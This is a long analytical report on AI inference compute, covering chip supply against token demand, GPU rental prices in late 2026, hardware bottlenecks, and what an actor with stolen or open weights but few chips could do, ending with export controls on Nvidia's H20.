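| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 65 billion |

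From the first row to the last, inputs get 16 times longer and output falls 40-fold. Most of that fall occurs because the chips process more input for each answer. The total number of tokens they process falls less than threefold.

The 500 million figure is also probably too low for agents. Epoch AI assumed that the system processes all 128,000 tokens of every request from scratch, but an agent mostly resends the same text. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that in *AgentX*, a test that SemiAnalysis built from long coding sessions, a system can reuse stored results for over 95 percent of input tokens. At that rate, a 128,000-token request would contain fewer than 6,400 new tokens. Output would not rise twentyfold, because the rack still has to keep the stored results between turns and fetch them all for every token it writes, but it could well be several times higher than 500 million.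 That matters because Epoch AI's case for an approaching shortage depends mainly on requests of this length.

### Supply against demand

Epoch AI cited two figures for token use. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products, and the newsletter Exponential View estimated about 5 billion a second for all providers. Google's figure very likely includes input tokens. If Exponential View's does too, the right comparison is with the last column of the table, and these chips alone could process 13 to 36 times as many tokens as the whole world was using.

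But not all of that capacity is available to customers. Developers also need chips for training and research. Usage varies over the day, so a provider with enough chips on average can still run short at the busiest hour. The best closed models are probably also larger than Kimi K2.6, and Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5.5, which costs 7.5 times as much per output token, is significantly larger. Many of the chips also belong to companies that use them for something else. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that most AI computing probably doesn't go to the frontier developers.

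The argument for a coming shortage relies mostly on use growing faster than capacity. Epoch AI estimated that inference capacity grows 3.4-fold a year at a fixed model size and input length, as companies install more chips and each generation improves. Both token counts had grown about tenfold in a year. If both trends continue, the ratio of capacity to use will shrink by a factor of 2.9 each year. At that rate, a 13-fold margin would still last 2.4 years and a 36-fold margin 3.3 years.

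Epoch AI nevertheless thought a shortage was likely near, partly because programmers could use so many tokens. Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers \$300 of tokens a day, which buys about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6, along with the input. Meta's employees each used about a million output tokens a day. The world has roughly 30 million software engineers, and in a 2025 survey 47 percent of developers used AI daily. If that share of engineers used as many tokens as Meta's employees, they would need about 200 million output tokens per second. At Apple's full allowance they would need about 4 billion, which is eight times what the chips could supply with the longest inputs but less than the 6 billion they could supply with inputs of 25,000 tokens.

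The upper figure probably overstates demand. An allowance of \$300 a day is a ceiling, and most engineers may not reach it. If 14 million engineers each spent that much over 250 working days, the total would exceed \$1 trillion a year. Some employers would pay that much per engineer, but many would not, and whether there is a shortage depends on how much compute customers want at the price they have to pay.

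Growth in tokens also overstates growth in computing when customers switch to small models. Suppose all of last year's tokens came from a large model. This year people use ten times as many, but three quarters come from a small model that needs a tenth of the computing per token. Total computing then rises only 3.25-fold, slightly less than supply. Neither token count includes the size of the models used. Both also combine new input, re-read input and output, which load the hardware differently, and they don't separate the effect of better algorithms.

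Providers also can't process more tokens than their chips have capacity for. If the world processed ten times as many tokens after a year in which capacity grew 3.4-fold, either many chips had been idle or the average token came to need less computing. Growth at that rate is evidence that supply was keeping up with demand, though perhaps only because customers accepted smaller models.

Token use can grow much faster than spending. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reported that the average price per token fell by 39 percent from October to November 2026, so total spending rose by only 8 percent despite the 79 percent rise in use. Spending had risen by 40 percent the month before. EconoTimes thought prices fell because sellers were competing harder, but customers moving to cheaper models would also have lowered the average.

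Spending on computing may be a better guide to how much developers need, although it includes spending on training. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending at nearly \$10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and finds that OpenAI's was growing threefold a year. Growth of threefold to fourfold a year is close to the growth in supply and far below tenfold.

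Supply may also be growing faster than Epoch AI assumed in May, at least for agents. The raw arithmetic speed of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. That growth has slowed. After a surge in 2023, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. But newer chips also have better memory and better links between chips, which matter more for agents. Li (2026) built an index that includes these improvements in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Using that index, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that capacity for agents' work grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit arithmetic, a common measure of raw speed, grew 2.6-fold.

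### Rents, quotas and list prices

Anthropic launched its model Fable 5 in July 2026 at \$50 per million output tokens, twice the price of its Opus 5. A shortage of computing might explain the higher price, as many people concluded, but Fable 5 was also a better model, so customers may have been willing to pay more for it, and it may need more computing per token. We can't tell from the price of a new product which explanation is right. Google's plan to double the prices of two existing Gemini 4 models is better evidence of a shortage because the products stay the same, though Google may have been ending an introductory offer.

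The rent of an AI chip is a cleaner measure, because a chip doesn't improve after its release. The rent of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, would normally fall as better chips arrive. Instead, it rose from \$2.69 to \$3.28 an hour in the month to early September, according to 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reportedly because companies that couldn't get enough of the newest chips were renting old ones. Scott (2026) reported in *Nebius (NASDAQ* that the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four kinds of Nvidia chip by 17 to 21 percent from 1 October.

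Rents then began to fall. The table combines the September figures with those in a Cailian Press report, which SpaceX资讯 (2026) reposted as *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. Both sets of figures came from Ornn, a trading platform for computing power. The peaks are calculated from the percentage falls in the later report.

| Chip | Hourly rent, 7 September | Autumn peak | 23 November |
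|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | \$4.56 | about \$7.80 (11 November) | \$6.53 |
| B200 | \$6.75 | about \$9.90 (8 November) | \$9.07 |
| B300 | not reported | about \$14.30 (mid-October) | \$10.87 |

The market became very tight within about two months and then eased a little. In late November, the H200 still cost 43 percent more than in early September, and the B200 34 percent more. News reports at the time concentrated on the falls from the peak, which were 16 percent for the H200 and 24 percent for the B300.

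Reported rents also depend on whether they come from actual deals or advertisements. In mid-October, an index of actual deals put the H100 at \$2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was \$3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at \$2.74 an Hour* (2026). Comparing September's deals with October's advertisements would therefore show a rise, even though rents may have fallen.

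The most striking sign of spare capacity came from SpaceX, which rents out large numbers of AI chips. SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX had cut the rent of small groups of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, from \$15–15.50 an hour to \$10–12. The cut nearly eliminated the premium that small customers had been paying over large ones, such as Anthropic and Google, to get any chips at all. SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX was already offering to others for early 2027 at about \$5 an hour, 23 percent below the market rent. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply in the same weeks.

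Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied that the company's average GPU rental price was rising. He said that groups of up to about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper, while some large, tightly connected groups were getting more expensive (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 2026). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but this split is plausible, since frontier developers need many connected chips and most other customers don't. On 28 November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that B200 rental prices had risen again within a week.

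Anthropic's decision doesn't show that it needs less computing. Its spending on computing was still growing about fourfold a year, and a company installing newer chips may give up old ones because it can serve its models more cheaply without them. SpaceX also had its own reasons to cut rents early. It leases mostly on short contracts and expects large deliveries of Nvidia's next-generation chips in 2027.

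Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, suggested that new American limits on Chinese companies' remote access to chips might also be adding slack to the market by freeing some chips for everyone else. If so, part of the slack exists because Chinese companies are short of chips. The limits can't explain all of it, since B300 rents peaked about a month before the rule took effect, though sellers may have anticipated it.

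Quotas are evidence of a shortage in the strict sense. By May 2026, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic had reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours and was encouraging them to work at other times. Customers paying a fixed monthly price had wanted more than the company could provide at those hours. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May that cloud companies' AI chips were sold out. In July, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said his company was still short of supply, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expected demand to exceed capacity in both 2026 and 2027.

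Executives often tell investors that demand exceeds supply, but their companies are also spending heavily on that belief. Amazon planned to spend \$220 billion in 2026, and Epoch AI put the industry's AI investment at close to \$1 trillion a year. This spending, like Nvidia's sales, mostly reflects the demand companies expect once the chips are running. Those expectations could be wrong, as they were when equally confident telecommunications companies laid too much fibre. High investment also makes a future shortage less likely, because it adds supply.

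The evidence fits a market that was tight from about August to early November, with shortages at peak hours and of large connected groups of chips, and then eased somewhat. It doesn't fit a steadily worsening shortage or a glut.

### What sets the limit

When an operator can't serve more customers, buying more chips may not help. The limit may be memory, electricity or money, and it can differ between companies.

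How much faster a new rack is also depends on the task. Nvidia's GB300 rack does 50 percent more arithmetic than the GB200 and has 54 percent more memory, but its memory bandwidth is the same. It should therefore be about 50 percent faster at reading long inputs, but hardly faster at writing answers for a small number of users. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that agents' tasks differ so much in the arithmetic, memory bandwidth and memory space they need that no single kind of chip suits them all, and that data centres will need a mixture.

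TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It planned to spend up to \$56 billion on expansion in 2026, and customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. New factories take years to build, so most of this spending will not relieve a shortage quickly. Memory became scarce too. The price of one type of ordinary computer memory almost quadrupled, from \$110 in May 2025 to \$415 in December.

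Agents also need more CPUs, the ordinary processors that run the programs and tools an agent calls. Quartz (2026) reported an estimate by the chip company AMD that data centres for chatbots had one CPU for every four to eight AI chips, while those for agents were moving towards one CPU per AI chip. AMD sells CPUs and benefits from this forecast, but the reasoning is sound, because a faster AI chip doesn't help an agent while it waits for a program to compile or a test to finish.

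In some places, the limit is electricity. Artificial Analysis built a test that counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt, because the availability and cost of power increasingly restrict what data centres can do. An operator short of power gains nothing from more chips of the same kind, but could gain a lot from chips that use less power. Power shortages may also explain why some servers go unsold while customers still want more computing capacity, since a company without a building and a power connection has nowhere to put a server. But they can't be the full explanation, because chips that were already running became cheaper to rent in November.

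Money doesn't seem to be the immediate limit on compute for the leading companies. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, based this conclusion on how Anthropic has paid for its expansion. Money may become a limit later. Frontier developers can increase their compute faster than the world's chip supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it, but once they have most of the chips, they can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI judged that making the total grow faster, when investment is already near \$1 trillion a year, would require dramatic changes in the economy.

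A lack of electricity may limit an American company that has the money and suppliers it needs, while a country under export controls may have enough electricity but not enough chips.

### Old capabilities on small models

Most customers don't need the newest model, so a shortage of capacity for frontier models need not affect them. Epoch AI expected that in a shortage the price of large models would rise, companies would reserve them for valuable work such as programming, and everyday users would move to smaller ones. Because small models improve quickly, those users might still be able to do everything they could before.

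Older AI capabilities have become plentiful. The chips in Epoch AI's capacity estimate could have generated every token the world was using many times over with Kimi K2.6, a model about as good as GPT-5 had been less than a year earlier. The supply of a fixed capability also keeps growing, because hardware capacity rises 3.4-fold a year and better algorithms triple the results each chip produces, by Gundlach and colleagues' rough estimate. Together, these gains multiply the possible number of results by about ten every year. Gundlach and colleagues' interval for the algorithmic gain is 1.5 to 7, which puts the combined factor between about 5 and 24.

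An old capability would stay scarce only if demand for its results grew about tenfold each year. Demand may grow that fast for a year or two after a useful ability first becomes cheap, but this is unlikely to last for fixed tasks such as translation. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported an upper-bound estimate that nearly two billion AI agents, about one for every four people, could soon exist if they ran on cheap models.

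The two markets are linked because small models run on the same chips as large ones. When frontier developers bid up chip rents, costs rise in both. B200 rents rose by 34 percent in the eleven weeks to 23 November. At Gundlach and colleagues' rate, better algorithms would have cut the computing needed for a given result by about 21 percent in that time. The same result would therefore have become about 7 percent more expensive for someone renting B200s by the hour. Operators that owned their chips, or had fixed their rent in advance, would still have saved the 21 percent.

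## What can an actor with a capable model but few chips do?

Few organisations have enough computing power to train a capable model, but anyone can download an open-weight one, and a thief could copy the weights of a closed one. Running the model still takes chips, so its usefulness to an actor with few of them depends on how much computing power each task needs and how many tasks the actor wants done.

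### What free weights save

Toby Ord addressed this question in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* in February 2025 and revised his answer for GovAI that October. He considered a scenario in which developers stop making their models much larger and instead improve them by using 100 times as much inference compute per task. The same chips could then run only 1 percent as many tasks or, equivalently, the same number of copies 100 times more slowly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. After a hundredfold rise in inference per task, they could run tens of thousands of copies at that speed, or millions that work no faster than people.

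A thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference. If training costs *T*, each task costs *c* and the thief wants *n* tasks, the share of the total cost that free weights save is

*T* / (*T* + *n·c*)

Suppose someone steals a model that cost \$1 billion to train and wants to run 10 billion tasks on it. At 10 cents a task, inference also costs \$1 billion, so the theft halves the total cost. At \$10 a task, inference costs \$100 billion, and the theft saves about 1 percent. In February, Ord wrote that inference would be "the lion's share" of a large-scale thief's costs. He concluded that open-weight models would become less dangerous as well as less useful, since anyone who downloads one must also pay for inference.

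But a thief who wants only 1,000 tasks saves nearly all of the billion dollars by getting the weights for free, because inference costs only \$10,000 even at the higher price. Ord's report for GovAI makes an exception for this case. Someone who needs only a few valuable results, such as information about chemical or biological weapons, can afford very long runs, which make more models good enough for the purpose. So Ord wrote in October that inference scaling would only "somewhat" reduce the value of keeping weights secure. He had also described such runs in February, but only as a problem for laws that regulate models above a set amount of training compute.

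Long inference runs can make up for a lot of missing training. Ord's piece for Forethought gives a rule of thumb that ten times more inference does as much as about five times more training compute, so 10,000 times more inference does as much as about 630 times more training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later found that about 25 times as much inference replaces ten times as much training, which is almost exactly the same rate. But Ord warned that many methods reach a plateau that no amount of inference can overcome, and that getting past it takes substantial research. An actor with only the weights and a few chips may not be able to do that research.

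His main argument also depends on when developers use the extra inference. If they use it during training, the finished weights already contain much of the benefit. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program by Google's DeepMind that taught itself the board game Go. It picked its moves by searching through thousands of possible continuations, and DeepMind then trained its network to choose the same moves without searching. After 29 million games, the program was rated 5,185 with search, when the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search it was rated 3,055, which is professional level. Someone who stole that network could have played at that level with almost no inference.

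Ord was unsure whether repeating this cycle would work for language models, but something similar has happened on a smaller scale. GPT-5.2 needed less than an eighth of the tokens that o4-mini had used eight months earlier to get the same score in mathematics. A thief with only the older weights would miss that saving. Stolen weights therefore lose value quickly, and to keep up, the thief would have to steal again or use an open-weight model as good as the newer one.

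### What one rack can do

Epoch AI's throughput model from the previous section gives a sense of what "few chips" means. One rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6 produces about 400,000 output tokens per second on short requests. Epoch AI assumed that each user expects at least 35 tokens (about 26 words) per second, which is faster than anyone reads. At that speed, one rack can serve about 11,400 streams of text at once (400,000/35).

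Longer inputs make this figure much lower. Epoch AI's worldwide total for inputs of 128,000 tokens is one fortieth of its total for inputs of 8,000. Applying the same ratio to one rack gives 10,000 tokens per second, or about 290 streams. The last two columns of the table show how many tasks the rack could finish in a day before and after a hundredfold increase in the output each task requires.

| Input per request | Output tokens per second | Streams at 35 tokens per second | Tasks a day at 10,000 output tokens each | Tasks a day at 1 million output tokens each |
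|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 400,000 | 11,400 | 3.5 million | 35,000 |
| 25,000 tokens | 120,000 | 3,400 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 128,000 tokens | 10,000 | 290 | 86,000 | 860 |

These figures assume a full rack that is busy around the clock, weights compressed to 4 bits each, speculative decoding, and 1,000 tokens of output per request. A rack running a larger model would produce less. The lower two rows are rougher than the first because Epoch AI's worldwide totals also include the newer GB300 racks.

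The figure of 290 assumes no caching. Caching would raise it for agents, up to a limit set by the rack's memory. The rack has 13.4 terabytes, and the model's weights take up half a terabyte. The cached results for each stream of 128,000 tokens take up about 4.5 gigabytes, so at most about 2,900 streams fit at once. That is ten times the uncached figure, but the processors may reach full capacity before the memory fills.

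With inputs of 25,000 tokens, one rack could supply about 10,000 people with a million output tokens a day each, the rate at which Meta's employees use them. Between eight and nine racks could supply all 85,000 of those employees if they spread their use evenly over the day. At late November's rent for the closely related B200, a rack's 72 chips would cost about \$650 an hour, or \$5.7 million a year, which a medium-sized company or any government could afford. The compressed weights would fit in the memory of three of the rack's chips, although so few chips would run the model far less efficiently.

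The leading developers have thousands of times as much computing power as one GB200 rack. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A GB200 rack does 8-bit arithmetic about as fast as 180 H100s, so OpenAI had the equivalent of more than 9,000 racks.

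### What more chips would buy

Much of this computing goes to serving customers. OpenAI has about a billion users, and an actor that wants the model only for its own use doesn't need to serve them. But on ChinaTalk, Lennart Heim described how a chip shortage compounds. A company that can serve one million people instead of ten million collects less training data and earns less revenue, so it can buy fewer chips for the next model.

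Having a capable model's weights doesn't remove this problem. Someone who stole the weights can hardly sell access openly, and a company that serves a popular open-weight model competes with every other company serving it, which keeps margins thin. A government or a wealthy backer can pay for chips without any customers, so the loop matters most to companies that depend on their revenue.

More chips also improve answers, because a model can reason for longer or make more attempts, but an actor with few chips can use this extra compute selectively. Ord notes in a GovAI report that a user might spend 1,000 times as much inference on a hard mathematical problem as on an easy one, whereas a model made larger through training uses more compute on every task. Someone with one rack can reserve it for the few tasks that matter most and give the rest to a small model. The first rack is therefore worth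 much more to its owner than the thousandth, and an actor with a tenth of a rival's chips usually gets more than a tenth of the benefit.

Developers also use inference to train the next model. DeepSeek's R1 wrote about 5.3 million answers during one stage of its training. If they averaged 10,000 tokens, one rack running a model like Kimi K2.6 could write as much in a day and a half, though updating the weights would take more computing. Training of this kind has since become much larger. According to GovAI, the American company xAI used about 10²⁶ operations on such training for Grok 4, released in July 2025. One rack would need more than four years to do that many operations, even at its full rated speed for 4-bit arithmetic, which training runs don't reach. An actor with one rack can therefore adapt a model it already has but can't train a frontier model.

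### How chips speed up research

The remaining use of inference is research on AI itself. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in what models can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if finding better algorithms itself takes a lot of computing, which could make it hard for talented researchers with few chips to keep up. Heim argued on ChinaTalk that finding them often does take a lot of computing, because many efficiency gains come from running large numbers of experiments. He added that research competes with customers for the same chips inside every leading company.

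Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

AI research needs researchers to come up with ideas and chips to test them. A developer with the same staff but a tenth of the research compute would progress about 35 percent as fast. This figure is only an illustration, because it relies on assumed exponents for staff and compute.

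A chip shortage slows research more when AI agents do the work, because agents run on chips too. If agents did all of it, a developer with a tenth of the chips would have a tenth of the labour and computing for experiments, and would progress a tenth as fast. Developers are now somewhere between having humans do all the research and having agents do all of it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February.

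Estimates differ on how much agents have already sped up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributed about 80 percent of the past year's acceleration at the company to AI. Tadepalli replied that a company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive, and that counting those extra chips brings AI's share below 50 percent. Outsiders can't easily check either figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tadepalli's estimate is more discouraging for an actor with few chips, because it implies that a copied model would speed up research less without more chips to go with it.

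Choosing better experiments could partly make up for a shortage of chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight AI research problems. In each, a model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent ran them for up to 40 hours on a single H100. Twenty-four human experts attempted the same problems under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the baseline. If that attempt took 20 hours to reach a score and the model took 10, the model's multiplier was 2.

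The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months. If an actor with few chips has the same model as a rival, both get the same multiplier, so the ratio of their effective computing for experiments doesn't change. If the actor's model is six months older, the trend implies that each of its chip hours achieves only a quarter as much. With a tenth of the rival's chips, it would then have about a fortieth of the rival's effective computing. But an actor that stole the newest model could get as much out of its experiments as a developer with four times as many chips and a six-month-old model.

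That trend may be weak evidence about frontier research. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that fit on one chip and have quick, reliable scores. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, both tested models' multipliers fell by half or more, though with so few problems this could be chance. A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on the same chip, which isn't the same as needing half as many chips. The models' final scores, regardless of the time taken, improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months. None of the 540 classified submissions contained a genuinely new component.

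Thinking harder between experiments may help a little. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep working until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished, it seemed to get 1.38 times as much out of each hour, for 53 percent more money. The interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. The thinking also uses chips, in addition to those running the experiments. A run with Opus 5.5 cost \$282 on average, and the H100 accounted for at most \$100 of that, so most of the money went on tokens.

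Another difficulty is that some discoveries show up only in large experiments. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes a hypothetical new model design that saves 10 percent in a small training run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A researcher with one rack might test that design, see hardly any benefit and drop it. Davidson thinks this slows the leading companies only slightly, because they can test ideas at scale. It should be a bigger problem for someone who can't, unless the companies publish what they find.

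### Thresholds and contests

Whether this matters depends on the actor's goal. Some goals require reaching a fixed threshold, regardless of how much others achieve. Other goals are contests in which the larger effort tends to win.

A fixed threshold becomes easier for an actor with few chips to reach over time. If the work can be spread out, a job that takes 100 racks one day would take one rack 100 days. At Gundlach and colleagues' rate of algorithmic progress, which cuts the computing needed per result to about a third each year, the same rack would need 33 days after one year, 11 after two and less than 4 after three. To benefit from this progress, the owner would need newer open-weight models or published methods, but no new chips.

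In a contest, the same progress helps both sides. A standard model in economics puts an actor's chance of winning at its share of the total effort. If the actor has *x* chips, its rival has *y*, and each chip produces *q* results, the chance is

*q·x* / (*q·x* + *q·y*) = *x* / (*x* + *y*)

The *q* cancels out, so with a tenth of the rival's chips, the actor wins one time in 11 whether or not algorithms make both sides ten times more productive. It can improve its odds only by getting more chips or by using its chips better than the rival does.

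Heim argued on ChinaTalk that any given capability gets easier to reach, and also that ten times the compute means ten times as many AI agents. These arguments don't contradict each other, because the first is about thresholds and the second is about contests.

Real goals often combine a threshold with a contest. A threshold becomes a contest if only the first to cross it benefits, as when two companies race to patent the same drug. A contest can also include a threshold, because an actor whose model is too weak to do the work at all can't compete.

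### One dangerous question

A single question about making a weapon is close to a pure threshold. Ord's exception applies in full, and one rack can handle even an extreme run. An ordinary answer might take 1,000 tokens, so a run with 100,000 times as much inference, the most extreme case Ord considers, would take 100 million tokens. One rack could generate them in about four minutes with short inputs, or in just under three hours with inputs of 128,000 tokens. These times assume the work splits into many parallel attempts. One continuous chain of reasoning of the same length, at 35 tokens per second, would take 33 days.

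So a shortage of chips offers almost no protection here. But the extra inference may not help the actor much either. It can't supply missing knowledge, and someone still has to pick the right answer out of thousands of attempts, which in chemistry or biology usually means testing them in a laboratory. A person with the skill and equipment to do that needs less help from a model. It matters more to secure the weights of the most dangerous models and, before releasing any model, to limit the knowledge it contains or the answers it will give.

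### A long cyber campaign

An attacker probably needs larger budgets than those in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, because a campaign of computer attacks lasts longer than the report's tasks and faces defenders. Hacking tasks that take human experts longer also take agents more tokens. The report counts only the smallest budget that succeeded on each task, while an attacker's failed attempts use tokens too.

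Even so, one rack could support a targeted campaign. If each attempt took a million output tokens with long inputs, the rack could support 860 attempts a day before any saving from caching. If each took a hundred times as many tokens, it could support eight or nine. That is enough to keep working on a handful of chosen organisations for months, but far too little to attack every organisation in a country at once, so the number of chips would limit a campaign on that scale.

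The defenders can use AI too, so part of the campaign is a contest to find faults in software first. The attacker has an advantage because one fault may be enough. Suppose an attacker with a tenth of the defenders' computing has a one in 11 chance of finding each fault first. If the software has 20 such faults and the outcomes are independent, the attacker has an 85 percent chance of finding at least one first. With a hundredth of the computing, that chance falls to 18 percent. A tenfold advantage in computing therefore protects the defenders much less than it might seem, though a hundredfold advantage helps a lot. In practice, defenders also lose time between finding a fault and getting every user to install the repair.

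The defenders' other advantage is a head start, because the companies that own the best models can let defenders use them to look for faults before anyone else has a comparable model. That head start disappears if a thief takes the weights on the day training finishes, however few chips the thief has.

### Use across an economy

When a whole economy uses AI, the benefits depend mainly on how much computing it has in absolute terms. A hospital that schedules its operations better benefits whether or not hospitals abroad do the same. The economy needs model weights for this, but most of the cost is in running them, so Ord's original argument applies fully.

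The number of chips needed depends on how intensively people use AI. By the previous section's figures, about 14 million software engineers worldwide use it daily. If they all used it as much as Meta's employees do, they would need about 1,400 racks. If they all used the full daily allowance that Apple gives some engineers, they would need about 34,000, compared with the roughly 48,000 racks of this generation that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Other professions would add to this demand. A country with a few hundred racks could give all its engineers an assistant for short tasks, but it couldn't let them all run long jobs with agents.

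As algorithms improve, the same chips can do more of this work, so a country with few chips can reach today's level of economy-wide use later without buying more. But where companies compete for the same customers, how much computing power each has relative to its rivals also matters. A software company that can run its agents for an hour will lose business to one that can run them for a day, even if both use the same model and both are far more productive than they were the year before.

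### AI research

Of the four cases, AI research comes closest to a pure contest, at least for actors who want to lead. The actor with more chips runs more experiments with more agents, and any new method both sides learn about speeds up both.

Catching up with a given level of capability may be getting easier than many people assumed. According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. At 40 percent of their rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic, about 90 racks could perform that many operations in three months. That is around 1 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user took this as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller, unmonitored ones might soon be enough to train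 dangerous models.

But the developer with 90 racks would also need to know what to train and how. The computing for the final run doesn't include the experiments that led to the method, and the leading companies no longer publish most of their methods. Their budgets suggest how much computing they use beyond the final run. At late November's rents, three months on 90 racks would cost about \$130 million, or roughly 1.3 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's Josh You. Much of Anthropic's remaining spending goes toward serving customers, but even a small part of it would pay for many experiments as large as a final run.

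Someone who steals the methods along with the weights can skip many of those experiments. On ChinaTalk, Heim called new ideas "compute multipliers" and worried that people could pick them up at San Francisco parties. Chris Miller asked whether anyone can apply such ideas by following instructions, or whether they depend on experience that is hard to write down, as in chip manufacturing. Heim thought experience matters less in AI because the field is young. If he is right, an actor with few chips could follow the leaders at a distance as long as their ideas keep leaking, but it would need its own discoveries to overtake them.

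## Can export controls limit inference as well as training?

A government that uses export controls to limit a rival's supply of chips has to decide how to measure a chip's performance. The United States has mainly measured arithmetic speed, which matters most in training. During inference, a chip's memory often limits its speed instead, so a chip can be slow by the American measure and still be good at inference.

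### A slow chip with fast memory

Since October 2023 the main limit has been based on total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,832. Data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the chip's area, so that sellers can't escape the limit by splitting a large chip into small ones. Neither measure includes memory.

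Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay under these limits. Its TPP is 2,368, or 15 percent of the H100's. But as Venkat Somala pointed out in *Ban the H20* (2025), it has more memory than the H100 (96 gigabytes compared with 80) and moves data between memory and processor faster (4.0 terabytes a second compared with 3.4).

Suppose each chip runs a model with 70 billion weights, stored in 8 bits each. To write one token for every user, the chip fetches all 70 gigabytes once and does about two operations per weight for each user. The table shows the resulting output, ignoring the stored results that the chip must also fetch for each user.

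| Users served at once | H20, tokens per second | H100, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 49 |
| 30 | 1,700 | 1,500 |
| 100 | 2,100 | 4,900 |
| 300 | 2,100 | 14,100 |

The H20 is faster than the H100 with up to about 43 users. Beyond that, the H20 is limited by its processor's speed, and the H100 eventually becomes almost seven times faster.

Long contexts favour the H20 because they limit how many users each chip can serve at once. Once the weights are loaded, the H100 has 10 gigabytes of memory left and the H20 has 26. If each user's stored results take up one gigabyte, the H100 can serve 10 users and the H20 can serve 26, and the H20 generates about 2.5 times as many tokens per second. The H20's lead shrinks when an operator spreads a model over many chips, because the weights then fill less of each chip's memory. In the extreme case, the lead is about 20 percent, the same as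 the advantage in peak output that Somala gives.

Reading speed, however, depends on how fast a chip does arithmetic, so the H20 needs 4.7 seconds to read 10,000 new tokens with this model, while the H100 needs 0.7. The H20 therefore works well for a reasoning model that gets a short question and writes at length, but much less well for an agent that reads new files at every turn. Operators can get around this by using faster chips for reading and H20s for writing.

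### The argument for a ban

In early 2025 the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over \$16 billion. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, urged the government to stop the shipments, which it said would more than double the number of H20s in China. It argued that inference had become part of building models as well as using them, because developers now train on text written by other models and on the results of reinforcement learning. It also argued that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so each H20 took up manufacturing capacity that could have produced a better chip for an American buyer.

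IFP thought the shipments were probably already illegal under an older rule against supplying chips for Chinese supercomputers. To stay below its limit, the buyers would have had to split the chips among about 500 data centres, each with fewer than 2,700 H20s. IFP considered this unlikely because AI data centres benefit a lot from scale.

That is true of training, but a buyer who only wanted to run models would lose little by dividing the chips into smaller groups. A group of 2,700 H20s has about as much memory bandwidth as 19 racks of Nvidia's GB200, and one of those racks can serve thousands of users. The supercomputer rule would therefore hardly have limited the buyers' inference, even if they had obeyed it.

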